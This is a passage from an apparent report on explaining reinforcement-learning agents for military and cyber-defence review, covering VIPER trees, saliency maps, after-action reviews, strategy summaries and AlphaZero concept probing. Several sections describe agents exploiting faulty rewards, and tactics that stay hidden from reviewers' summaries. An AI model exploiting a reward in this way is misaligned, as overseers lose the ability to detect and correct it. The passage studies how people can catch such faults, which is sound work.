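The averages hide the decisions that matter most for oversight, because an unusual turn that the agent makes once in 50 flights has little effect on an average over thousands of ordinary turns. The paper also does not define the time span its rewards cover. If they cover only the next step, any decision that gives up immediate reward for a larger one later will seem to be a mistake.

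Analysts could explain a decision by restarting the simulator from the recorded state, forcing each alternative action in turn, letting the agent carry on and comparing the average returns over many runs. Those averages would not depend on the agent's own value estimates, which are always highest for the action it chose, but they would still depend on the simulator. The method also takes time, so it suits approval and investigation better than combat.

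### Decision trees and the VIPER algorithm

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the enemy is within 3,000 feet, with an action at the end of every branch. The obvious way to turn a network's policy into a tree is to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them, but the tree will make small mistakes that take it into states the network never visited. It has no examples for those states, so the mistakes grow.

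VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, corrects this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

1. The trained network plays several games. The software records each state and the action the network took.
2. The software gives each state a weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the gap between the value of the state and the value of the worst action available there.
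3. It draws a sample from the record, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to the sample.
4. The new tree plays several games. The software adds every state the tree reached to the record, along with the action the network would have taken there.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keeps the tree that performs best.

The weights concentrate the tree's limited size on decisions with serious consequences. Suppose the three actions have values of 10, 9.8 and 9.5 in one state, and 10, 9 and −40 in another. The states' weights are 0.5 and 50, so the second appears in the sample 100 times as often. These values come from the network, so if they don't reflect the danger of a state, VIPER will give that state too little weight.

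Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong, a simple tennis video game, with seven inputs describing the ball and the paddle. A tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together) matched the network's perfect score of 21. A similar algorithm without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For a simulated running robot, a task closer to flying an aircraft than Pong is, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% lower than the network.

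They were more interested in decision trees that a computer could check than in trees that people could read. In a simplified version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. They then used a solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, to try to prove that the tree never misses the ball. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. They fixed the fault by adding one question to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never misses.

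The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. A proof about a surrogate therefore does not guarantee anything about the agent it imitates, and a developer who wants that guarantee has to deploy the tree itself. For an aircraft, this would mean accepting whatever performance the tree has lost. The proof also requires an exact mathematical model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had one for their simplified game but not even for the Atari version of Pong, and nobody has an exact model of how an enemy will behave.

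People may not understand the tree either. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 endings. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone can trace the questions behind a single action in a VIPER tree, but that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. Better algorithms may help somewhat, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

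Decision trees are still the most common surrogate policies. Of the 34 works on surrogates in Saulières's survey, 17 use trees, and most of the others use graphs or short programs. Another 54 works train a policy that is readable from the start, without a surrogate.

### Fidelity and rare tactics

Researchers often judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent:

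fidelity = states where both choose the same action / all states compared

A tree can have high fidelity and still omit the tactic that reviewers most need to see. Suppose that engineers compare a tree with an agent in 10,000 states from simulated flights, and that the agent uses an unusual manoeuvre in 100 of them. The tree never uses the manoeuvre, choosing a conventional turn in those 100 states, and it agrees with the agent in 9,500 of the other 9,900. Its fidelity is 95%, but anyone who read it would conclude that the agent flies conventionally. Even a tree with 99% fidelity could omit the manoeuvre, if it matched the agent in all the other states.

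Bastani and colleagues prove a more extreme version. In their example, an agent moves along a row of states, with a turn-off to the largest reward near the left end. With a time limit of 300 steps, the best policy earns 300. A policy that always goes left makes the best choice in every state it visits except the turn-off, which it misses, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, but it reaches a slightly smaller reward at the other end and earns over 299. A surrogate that agrees with the best policy more often can therefore perform worse than one that agrees less often.

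VIPER's weights reduce the problem when a wrong action in a rare state would be disastrous. They do not help if the unusual manoeuvre is only slightly better than the conventional one and no available action is terrible. Testers could report fidelity separately for unusual manoeuvres, but only for those they have already noticed. They might learn more from the states where the tree and the agent disagree. In the example above there are 500 such states, and the manoeuvre accounts for a fifth of them, compared with 1% of the full set. An experienced pilot could review recordings of those 500 states in far less time than all 10,000.

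### State diagrams and behaviour trees

A state diagram shows the situations an agent passes through as points and its actions as arrows between them. Foley and colleagues made these diagrams for the two CAGE 2 attackers by recording each action, whether it succeeded and what changed on the network. In the diagrams, B-line's direct route already looks different from Meander's slower spread in the first few steps.

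This difference led to a rule a person can remember. If the attacker scans two different machines in its first four steps, it is Meander. The defender had one policy for each attacker and a controller that chose between them. The choice mattered because the policy trained against B-line averaged −12.95 against B-line and −269.64 against Meander. An earlier controller, trained with RL, identified B-line 76.8% of the time but never identified Meander. The rule identified both attackers every time. With the same pair of policies, replacing the learned controller with the rule improved the average score against Meander from −21.21 to −17.32 and hardly changed the score against B-line.

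This is a rare case where an explanation improved an agent. It was an easy case because both attackers follow scripts, and the diagrams recovered what the scripts already contained. A learned attacker could change its opening moves once the rule became known. Foley and colleagues did not draw a diagram of their own defenders, whose policies are much harder to summarise.

Engineers use behaviour trees in robotics and video games to organise a task into steps. A tree's end points test conditions or carry out actions, and each returns "running", "success" or "failure". Other nodes control what happens next. A sequence node moves on to the next step only after the previous one succeeds, a fallback node tries another option when one fails, and a parallel node runs several steps at once. An operator can see at any moment which branch is active.

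Automated network defenders have used behaviour trees since at least 2024. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) cites two earlier defenders in which a tree switches between learned policies as the attacker's behaviour changes. An operator can read the tree to see why the defender switched, but each policy is still a neural network. The arrangement is similar to Lockheed Martin's selector in the AlphaDogfight Trials, except that people can read the rule for switching.

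In their own experiment, Potteiger and colleagues used a tree to train an attacker. They gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities, flooding machines with traffic and breaking in with little chance of detection. The tree sets out four stages: flood at least three machines, enter the enterprise subnet, reach the operational server and keep disrupting it. The attacker earns rewards for completing steps in the tree, and its neural network receives the current stage as an input.

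Neither scripted attacker disrupted the server against two strong defenders, Cardiffuni and KEEP. The attacker that followed the tree and had both new abilities disrupted it in 67% of steps against Cardiffuni and 63% against KEEP. An attacker trained with the ordinary CAGE 2 reward disrupted it in 24% and 15% of steps, respectively. After Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the new attacker, disruptions fell to zero, but KEEP scored slightly lower against the scripted attackers.

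The tree in this experiment is a plan that people wrote before training, so it cannot reveal a strategy the agent discovered. An observer can use it to see how far the attack has progressed, but the network still decides which machine to attack. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours designing for interpretability from the start. It criticises explanations that justify an action afterwards without affecting whether the agent may take it, and proposes a defender in which measures of interpretability influence both training and the check an action must pass before it runs.

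### Watching an attacker learn

Most explanation methods start with a trained agent, but in *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) record what happens while the agent is still learning. They trained attacking agents on simulated networks of 12 to 500 machines in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on company networks. Security teams could use such agents to test their defences if the attacks are realistic.

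Goel and colleagues explain the agents at two levels. At the strategic level, they track the course of the attack, including how much the agent explores and how its rewards change once it controls half the network. At the tactical level, they track the value the agent assigns to each action, averaged over the states it visits. On chain-shaped networks of 22 and 100 machines, the action with the highest value by episode 35 was cracking a password store to obtain login details. On the network of 500 machines, the agent instead came to value probing a machine to see whether it runs Windows. They interpret this as a strategy of gaining visibility before attacking.

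The tactical records also revealed two failures in training. One involved prioritised experience replay, which repeats the experiences whose results differed most from the agent's predictions. It lowered rewards on the two largest networks, although engineers often assume that it speeds up learning. The reward curve showed that the agent did worse, but not why. The prediction errors stayed high, which suggested that training kept returning to surprising events that taught the agent little.

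The other failure appeared in a different type of agent on the largest network. Between episodes 19 and 25, the entropy of its policy fell almost to zero, meaning its choices became almost deterministic. Its rewards were still improving then and worsened only later. A developer monitoring the entropy could have stopped the training before the rewards began to fall.

These tools are good for debugging, and developers of defending agents could use them too, but they are less reliable as accounts of strategy. The paper's introduction cites connecting to a Git service, which stores program code, as a low-value action that inflates the reward without advancing the attack. The results describe the same action as one of the "critical pivoting actions" that agents favour on the largest network. A high value is consistent with both descriptions, and Goel and colleagues do not report blocking the action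 to test whether the attack becomes less effective.

### Saliency maps and untested stories

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that early researchers using saliency maps often explained an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. It collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. In 40 of the claims, the researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but they offered further experimental support for only three. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

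Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on Atari games, using versions in which they could change the situation itself and not just the picture. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel shows up brightly on saliency maps, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, its brightness changed considerably with its position. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the maps seem to suggest, a tunnel should be about equally bright wherever it is.

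The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The displayed score was surprisingly salient. Changes to it harmed the agent's play by differing amounts, but the saliency maps stayed much the same.

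Atrey and colleagues conclude that a saliency map is a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour and does not explain it by itself. They recommend stating each claim in three parts: which concept is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour follows. Researchers can then change the concept in the simulator and check whether the agent behaves as predicted. For the air traffic agent, the claim would be that the no-fly zone is salient because the agent has learned to locate it, and that the agent therefore flies around it. Moving the zone could show that this claim is false.

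Defenders of saliency maps can fairly reply that Atrey and colleagues tested only one type of agent on two games. Its inputs were pictures, in which a concept such as a tunnel is spread over many pixels. A saliency map would be harder to misread for a fighter agent that receives the enemy's range as a single number. The Breakout test also refutes only the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear. The agent may have learned to aim at them in the places where they usually appeared in training. In Amidar, the map highlighted the score, and the agent did turn out to depend on it, which few people would have guessed.

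These replies support using the maps to find questions, a use that Atrey and colleagues accept, but they do not justify relying on an untested map to approve a weapon. An agent that aims only at tunnels in familiar places is harmless in Breakout, but testers must detect when a missile-evasion tactic works only in familiar geometry.

### Superhuman strategies in simple models

Andrulis and colleagues think a simplified surrogate model is unlikely to preserve a superhuman strategy in any meaningful way. The best strategies may depend on many small distinctions, and a model simple enough to read may omit too many of them to keep the strategy's advantage. Even rules that are individually readable become incomprehensible when there are too many of them.

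The size of VIPER's trees supports this objection, even though one of them played Pong perfectly. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, but a perfect score required 769 nodes, about six times as many. If the same pattern holds in harder tasks, the part of a strategy that puts an agent ahead of people will take the most nodes to write down. Pong also depends on quick reactions and involves little of the long-term planning that Andrulis and colleagues have in mind.

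A surrogate can still be useful if it covers only part of an agent's behaviour. A small decision tree describing the agent's ordinary flying, and a list of the states where the agent departs from it, would show reviewers where the unusual tactics are, though not why they work. Engineers can also fit a surrogate to the states around a single decision, where a tree with a few questions may be enough to describe what the agent does. Neither approach preserves the whole strategy, and an operator has to know which states the surrogate does not cover.

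Andrulis and colleagues' objection about move 37 is that explanations assume an expert who already knows the right action. This is a serious problem for saliency maps and surrogates, because experts normally judge them by whether they make sense, and a superhuman tactic may not. The objection applies less to methods that don't depend on the expert knowing the best action. Checking the Pong tree with a solver required only a precise statement of what must never happen. An operator reading reward bars does not need to know whether attacking is right, but can ask whether the expected damage is plausible given what intelligence officers know about the enemy.

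Andrulis and colleagues propose explanations of this kind for strategic agents. The agent's software would project future events and the opponent's behaviour, let the user explore what-if scenarios, show the risks, and warn when a situation is unlike those in training. AlphaGo's search already produced such projections, as continuations of the game. A staff officer who cannot judge a whole plan may well be able to reject one projected step, for example because the enemy would not retreat at that point.

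That officer would be checking the simulator as much as the agent, which is useful because simulator errors are a common source of bad tactics. But a projection of a long campaign has many branches, and somebody has to choose which ones to show. Andrulis and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, and leave future studies to show that explanations at this level are possible.

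## Reviewing an agent's behaviour with human experts

Researchers at Oregon State University, with DARPA funding, have tested explanations similar to those Andrulis and colleagues propose. They showed reviewers what an agent expected to happen next and gave them a fixed procedure for judging the agent. Without one, two people may reach different conclusions about the same agent only because they looked at different things.

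### The after-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader collects data during the exercise. In the review, the leader restates the exercise's objectives and asks the group what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. The group agrees on an account of events before it discusses shortcomings, and finishes with a plan for further training. Hospitals and fire services have since adopted the method.

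Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the review to RL agents and called the result AAR/AI. Soldiers in an Army review discuss their own performance in order to improve it. In AAR/AI, one person assesses an agent in order to decide when to rely on it:

1. A facilitator sets the rules of the review and describes the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
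3. The reviewer says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The reviewer watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, first unaided and then with the agent's explanation.
6. The reviewer says whether they would let the agent make this decision for them, and what they would change.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for later decisions, the reviewer sums up what went well and badly.

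Mai and colleagues tried this on a simplified version of StarCraft II. Each player defends two bases, one in an upper lane and one in a lower lane. In each round the player picks a lane and buys buildings that produce troops, or invests in future income. The troops march and fight without further orders, and each of the three types is effective against one of the others. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If both players' bases are still standing after 40 rounds, the player with the most damaged base loses.

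The agent searched two rounds ahead. Its explanation was a tree diagram of the four purchases it rated highest, the enemy's four best replies to its top choice, and the position it predicted would follow. Eleven students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI reviewed every third decision in one game. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive. Some students compared the purchases the agent had predicted for the enemy with what the enemy then bought, which a reviewer can do without knowing the best move.

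Other students read too much into the diagram. Several were certain of the agent's long-term plan, and one described "a whole game plan from the beginning", although the agent never looked beyond two rounds. Two experienced players were especially critical of its choices, and one said of a purchase that "there's clearly a better answer". The study did not establish whether the player or the agent was right. Experts also thought move 37 was a mistake at first, so an expert's objection is a good reason to investigate a tactic but does not prove it faulty.

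*Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes a second study, of 22 people, in which some participants saw the full tree and others saw only the values of the agent's possible next actions. Those who saw only values reported "bugs" that were merely disagreements with the agent's strategy. Some who saw the tree's predictions could point to errors in the agent's logic. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, ten never opened any further branches. They saw only what the designers had chosen to show first, so that choice matters a great deal.

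### Finding faults with and without the procedure

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with the same game. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. Everyone saw the same tree diagrams and looked for problems in two of the agent's decisions, which contained ten known faults. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use AAR/AI. The others only had to say what the agent had done, and could search the diagrams in any order.

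The faults came from the agent's own networks, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too small to notice. In one fault, the agent predicted two new troops from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it gave one purchase a 99% chance of winning and an almost identical purchase a 0.1% chance.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
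| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

According to the paper's summary, people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any given fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. On average, they found about three times as large a share of the faults. The improvement is still large, and AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) reports that it impressed DARPA enough to extend the project's funding by a year. But reviewers using the procedure missed more than three quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports were false alarms. The software also made them finish each row of the diagram before starting another, so part of the benefit may have come from a more thorough search and not from the questions.

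Khanna and colleagues imagine a test pilot using AAR/AI to decide when a person should override an aircraft's agent. The procedure could help the pilot notice a prediction that breaks the laws of flight, because the faults in the experiment were of this kind. The experiment gives little evidence about whether reviewers can judge a tactic that looks strange but breaks no rule. The tree diagram also works only for agents that predict future states. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on each decision, so the method is better suited to approving or investigating an agent than to supervising it in flight.

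### Tests with a known answer

Researchers need to know the right answer to score reviewers, so the simplest test is to ask people what the agent will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, the odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high as with simpler explanations or none. People did about as well with the method's explanations as with those written by human experts. Explanations also improved predictions in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), where people had to work out which tasks a simulated search-and-rescue team would carry out and when.

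These results are encouraging for an operator who needs to anticipate an agent's actions. They are less useful for deciding whether to approve the agent, because people can predict its actions without understanding them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore suggests also asking participants to identify the agent's goal, either overall or over its next few actions.

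Dodge's test asks people to rank several agents from best to worst. Dodge first trained a neural network to play a larger version of noughts and crosses, with four in a row on a board of 36 squares. To create agents of different quality, Dodge then copied the network and added random noise to the weights in one layer of each copy. More noise usually makes an agent play worse, though the effect depends on the layer. Dodge calls the altered copies mutants, after a software engineering method in which testers insert small errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. Dodge made 24 mutants and kept five that, with the original, covered a wide range of skill. Each pair of agents played 1,000 games to establish the true order, from 4,470 wins for the original down to 503 for the worst mutant.

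Ten people then had up to two hours each to watch games, study charts of how the agents scored each square, and answer AAR/AI questions. Two ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the right place, while a random order would average one. Seven people correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but only three placed either of the middle two correctly. This is understandable because the third-best agent beat the fourth-best in only 526 of their 1,000 games.

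Dodge uses the term "explanation resolution", by analogy with a microscope, for the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people see. The study did not measure how much the charts added, because every participant had them and could also see who won. A comparison group that watched the games without charts would have shown the difference they made.

Armed forces could use mutants, agents deliberately damaged with random noise, to test their own reviewers. If a panel of pilots cannot tell a damaged agent from a sound one, its approval of a new agent means little. But random noise mostly makes an agent clumsy, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward may fly very well. A harder and more relevant test would be to train one agent on a deliberately faulty reward and ask the panel to pick it out.

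### Confident answers about the wrong goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people recruited online could identify an agent's goal with the help of an explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing lives as fast as possible. Participants saw one moment of a game and an explanation, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation.

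| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Own rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the videos helped people do clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The reward forecasts did so only for the agent that was trying to lose lives, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. Among people who saw the saliency maps, the most common answer was that this agent was eating dots. In a military review, the equivalent mistake would be to approve an agent that was working against its purpose.

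People could not tell which explanations had helped them. They rated their understanding almost as highly with the sentence as with the video, but their answers with the sentence were little better than guesses. With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and about 24% of those were right. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, but their answers with them were the second most accurate. An armed force that chose an explanation tool by asking pilots which one they found clearest could easily choose one that does not help them.

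Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. The median participant finished in 14 minutes, and trained reviewers with more time would probably do better. However, they report the same mix of high confidence and poor performance in two earlier studies, including *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They also cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining RL agents tested their methods on people.

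The video was the only explanation in the experiment that showed the agent playing. People may need to see more of what an agent does before they can use an explanation of its inputs or values. But an agent can fly millions of simulated hours, which is too many for people to watch.

### Choosing which moments to show

A strategy summary is a short set of clips from an agent's recordings. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula:

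I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the values the agent assigns to its best and worst actions there, and VIPER weights states in nearly the same way. The software runs the agent and keeps a fixed number of clips as a summary. When it finds a state with a larger gap than the least important one in the summary, it replaces that clip with the new state and the steps around it. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen, so that the summary does not fill up with near-identical scenes.

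Suppose a summary of an uncrewed aircraft's patrol has room for two clips. The values are invented.

| Moment | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missile closing | Turn hard: 6.0 | Fly straight: −40.0 | 46.0 |
| Fuel low | Return to base: 5.0 | Keep patrolling: −12.0 | 17.0 |
| Enemy aircraft in range | Fire: 9.0 | Turn away: 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Friendly aircraft ahead | Cut across its nose: 7.5 | Keep clear: 7.1 | 0.4 |
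| Nothing nearby | Hold course: 7.0 | Turn: 6.8 | 0.2 |

The summary shows the missile and the low fuel, where the agent does what any pilot would. It omits the agent's habit of cutting across friendly aircraft, which the agent favours because it saves a little time and the simulator does not model collisions. If the manoeuvre has a one-in-four chance of causing a collision, and a collision scores −100, its true value is 7.5 − 25 = −17.5. The true gap is then 24.6, which would rank this moment second. The same error in the agent's values produces the dangerous tactic and keeps it out of the summary.

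A sound but unfamiliar tactic can also disappear if the conventional alternative is nearly as good, as with VIPER's weights. In the earlier discounting example, the gap between the sacrifice and the safe option was only 0.85.

Summaries help people compare agents. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training judged their relative skill better than people who saw other summaries. But the paper notes that choosing moments with the largest gaps in estimated value between actions tends to show an agent's best performance, so it adds other criteria to show the agent's limitations too. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a method that shows a few "strategic states" scored significantly higher with users than a variant of VIPER. However, the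 agents in that study either hunted ghosts or ate food, which are much easier to tell apart than a good tactic and a subtle fault.

Other ways of choosing clips depend less on the agent's values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes sampling states by how often the agent encounters them, which shows typical behaviour but will usually miss a rare tactic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a way for users to search for clips of behaviour they specify. A pilot could ask for every pass close to a friendly aircraft, but would first have to suspect a problem.

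*I Don't Think So* (2021) builds summaries from states where two agents would act differently, because summarising each agent separately may show only what they have in common. This is probably the most useful approach for finding unfamiliar tactics. Reviewers could compare a new agent with one that flies conventionally, or an updated agent with the version they already approved, but they would still miss any fault that both agents share.

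*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) is a replay tool for reviewing cyber defence agents, built for the CAGE 2 network. It charts the defender's actions in each episode and, for any step, shows the defender's view of the network beside the network's true state. A reviewer could use this to spot the Cardiffuni agent's habit of using Remove on machines with no attacker to evict. Tholl and colleagues do not report testing whether the tool helps people find such problems.

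### Enemy plans in a NATO wargaming study

Military planners can also use RL to suggest what an enemy might do. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues for NATO's science and technology organisation, describes such a system. They built it at Frazer-Nash, a British consultancy, for a project of the UK defence laboratory Dstl. The agent controls the enemy, Red, and looks for plans that would defeat the planners' own side, Blue.

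In a coastal scenario, Red had to stop Blue from capturing a small territory. Chance and colleagues compared a reward for military results, a curiosity reward, and the two combined. The curiosity reward is larger when a second network fails to predict what happens next, so it encourages the agent to try unfamiliar situations. With both rewards, Red won 85% of its campaigns, 18 percentage points more than with the military reward alone and 14 more than with the curiosity reward alone.

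In an air scenario, Red had to destroy Blue's armoured units before they captured two bridges. The trained agent won 91% of 200 test campaigns, compared with 27% for a human-written plan. Chance and colleagues then tried to work out how it was winning, using a heatmap of where each unit spent its time over many campaigns and a tool that replayed single campaigns step by step.

In the replays, Red's aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's air defence range until all those assigned to attack the defences could strike together. The heatmap showed Red's fighters gathering in the south-west, where they shot down Blue aircraft heading to attack a satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to protect the station because the satellite's reports helped it win.

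The tools are good evidence of where the units went and in what order they fought, but weaker evidence of why. Red also earned a reward for every Blue unit it destroyed, so the fighters may have gone south-west because there were targets there. Chance and colleagues could have tested their explanation by switching off the satellite's reports, retraining the agent and seeing whether the fighters still went south-west. The heatmap can also hide a rare manoeuvre, as can the averages in Kar and colleagues' fighter study.

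Chance and colleagues themselves judged some of the winning strategies to be novel. They report no novelty score and no review in which outside officers compared the plans with existing doctrine. The curiosity reward does not show that a strategy is new to human experts, since a situation that a small network predicts poorly may be routine to an experienced planner. For example, waiting out of range and then attacking air defences all at once would probably not surprise many air force officers.

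The comparison of 91% with 27% shows that the agent beat one human plan in one simulator, but not how it would compare with a team of planners who could revise their plan after each defeat. In the coastal scenario, Blue followed a fixed course of action, so Red never faced an opponent who adapted. The air scenario's simulator also leaves out morale, fatigue and fuel. Chance and colleagues note that a real Red commander might reject some of the agent's plans as too risky.

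These weaknesses matter less for a tool that only suggests threats. Blue's planners can consider whether a real enemy could carry out a plan, and how to respond, without knowing why the agent chose it or whether it is new. They can ignore an unrealistic suggestion, as the X-31's test pilots could, and the main loss is the time spent studying it. The greater danger is that they prepare only for the plans the agent found and overlook one that its simulator could not represent.

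## Finding new concepts in a network and teaching them to experts

Chance and colleagues could watch their agent win a simulated campaign, but they had no measure of whether its plans were new to human experts. Researchers studying AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, have built such a measure by examining the network itself, and have used it to choose ideas to teach to chess grandmasters. If the method works, experts could learn some strategies that are now opaque and judge them as they would any other tactic.

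### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to recover a human concept from them. For a layer with activations z, it calculates

g(z) = w·z + b

where w·z means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. Researchers leave the network unchanged and adjust w and b until g(z) matches the concept as closely as possible over many positions. They then test the probe on positions it has not seen. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, they convert g(z) into a probability. The weights w form a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for one idea.

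In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero's network for more than a hundred concepts, using up to 100,000 positions from human games for each. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Others were scores that the chess program Stockfish calculates, such as king safety. The probes recovered many of these concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games.

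A probe may succeed only because a concept is easy to compute from the board position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw position and on an untrained network, and both kinds of probe did poorly on many concepts. In a training run of a million steps, probes could detect many concepts in the network only after about 32,000 steps.

Separate training runs sometimes produced agents that preferred different chess moves. In one well-known opening, experts consider two replies for Black equally good. One run gave the first reply a probability of 93%, while another gave the second reply 89%. An armed force that retrains an agent could likewise get different tactics that score equally well.

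A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the agent uses it. Probes are also limited to concepts that people have already defined. In AlphaZero's 20-layer network, probe accuracy typically stopped rising after about the tenth layer, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. If AlphaZero has learned concepts that people lack, those layers are a good place to look for them.

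### From a line of play to a concept vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the later layers for concepts that nobody had labelled. They wanted concepts that explain a plan rather than a single position, so they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rated lower, looking for a vector v that solves

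minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the layer's activations at one step of the chosen line and z⁻ those at the same step of a rejected line. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Minimising it makes most of them zero, so that v depends on few activations. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Taken literally, a v consisting only of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so a working version also has to require some minimum margin.

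Suppose a layer has only three activations and the required margin is 1. The values are invented.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 1, −3 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the chosen line exactly 1 higher each time.

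AlphaZero's 19th layer, one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations. With so many activations and so few comparisons, some vector will almost always fit, even if the lines differ only by accident. Schut and colleagues reduced the risk of accidental fits by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the plan and by ignoring pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from different points in training disagreed about the best move, because ideas that appear late in training are more likely to be advanced.

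The method worked well on ideas that people already had names for. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested it on puzzles that experts had grouped by strategic theme. The inequality held for about 92% of the test data in the 19th layer. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the better vectors, it solved more puzzles on the corresponding theme. This is evidence that the network uses these directions rather than merely containing them, but only for human themes, not for the newly discovered concepts.

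### Filtering the candidates

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker network. For each candidate, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then looked for a student, the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

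The researchers trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

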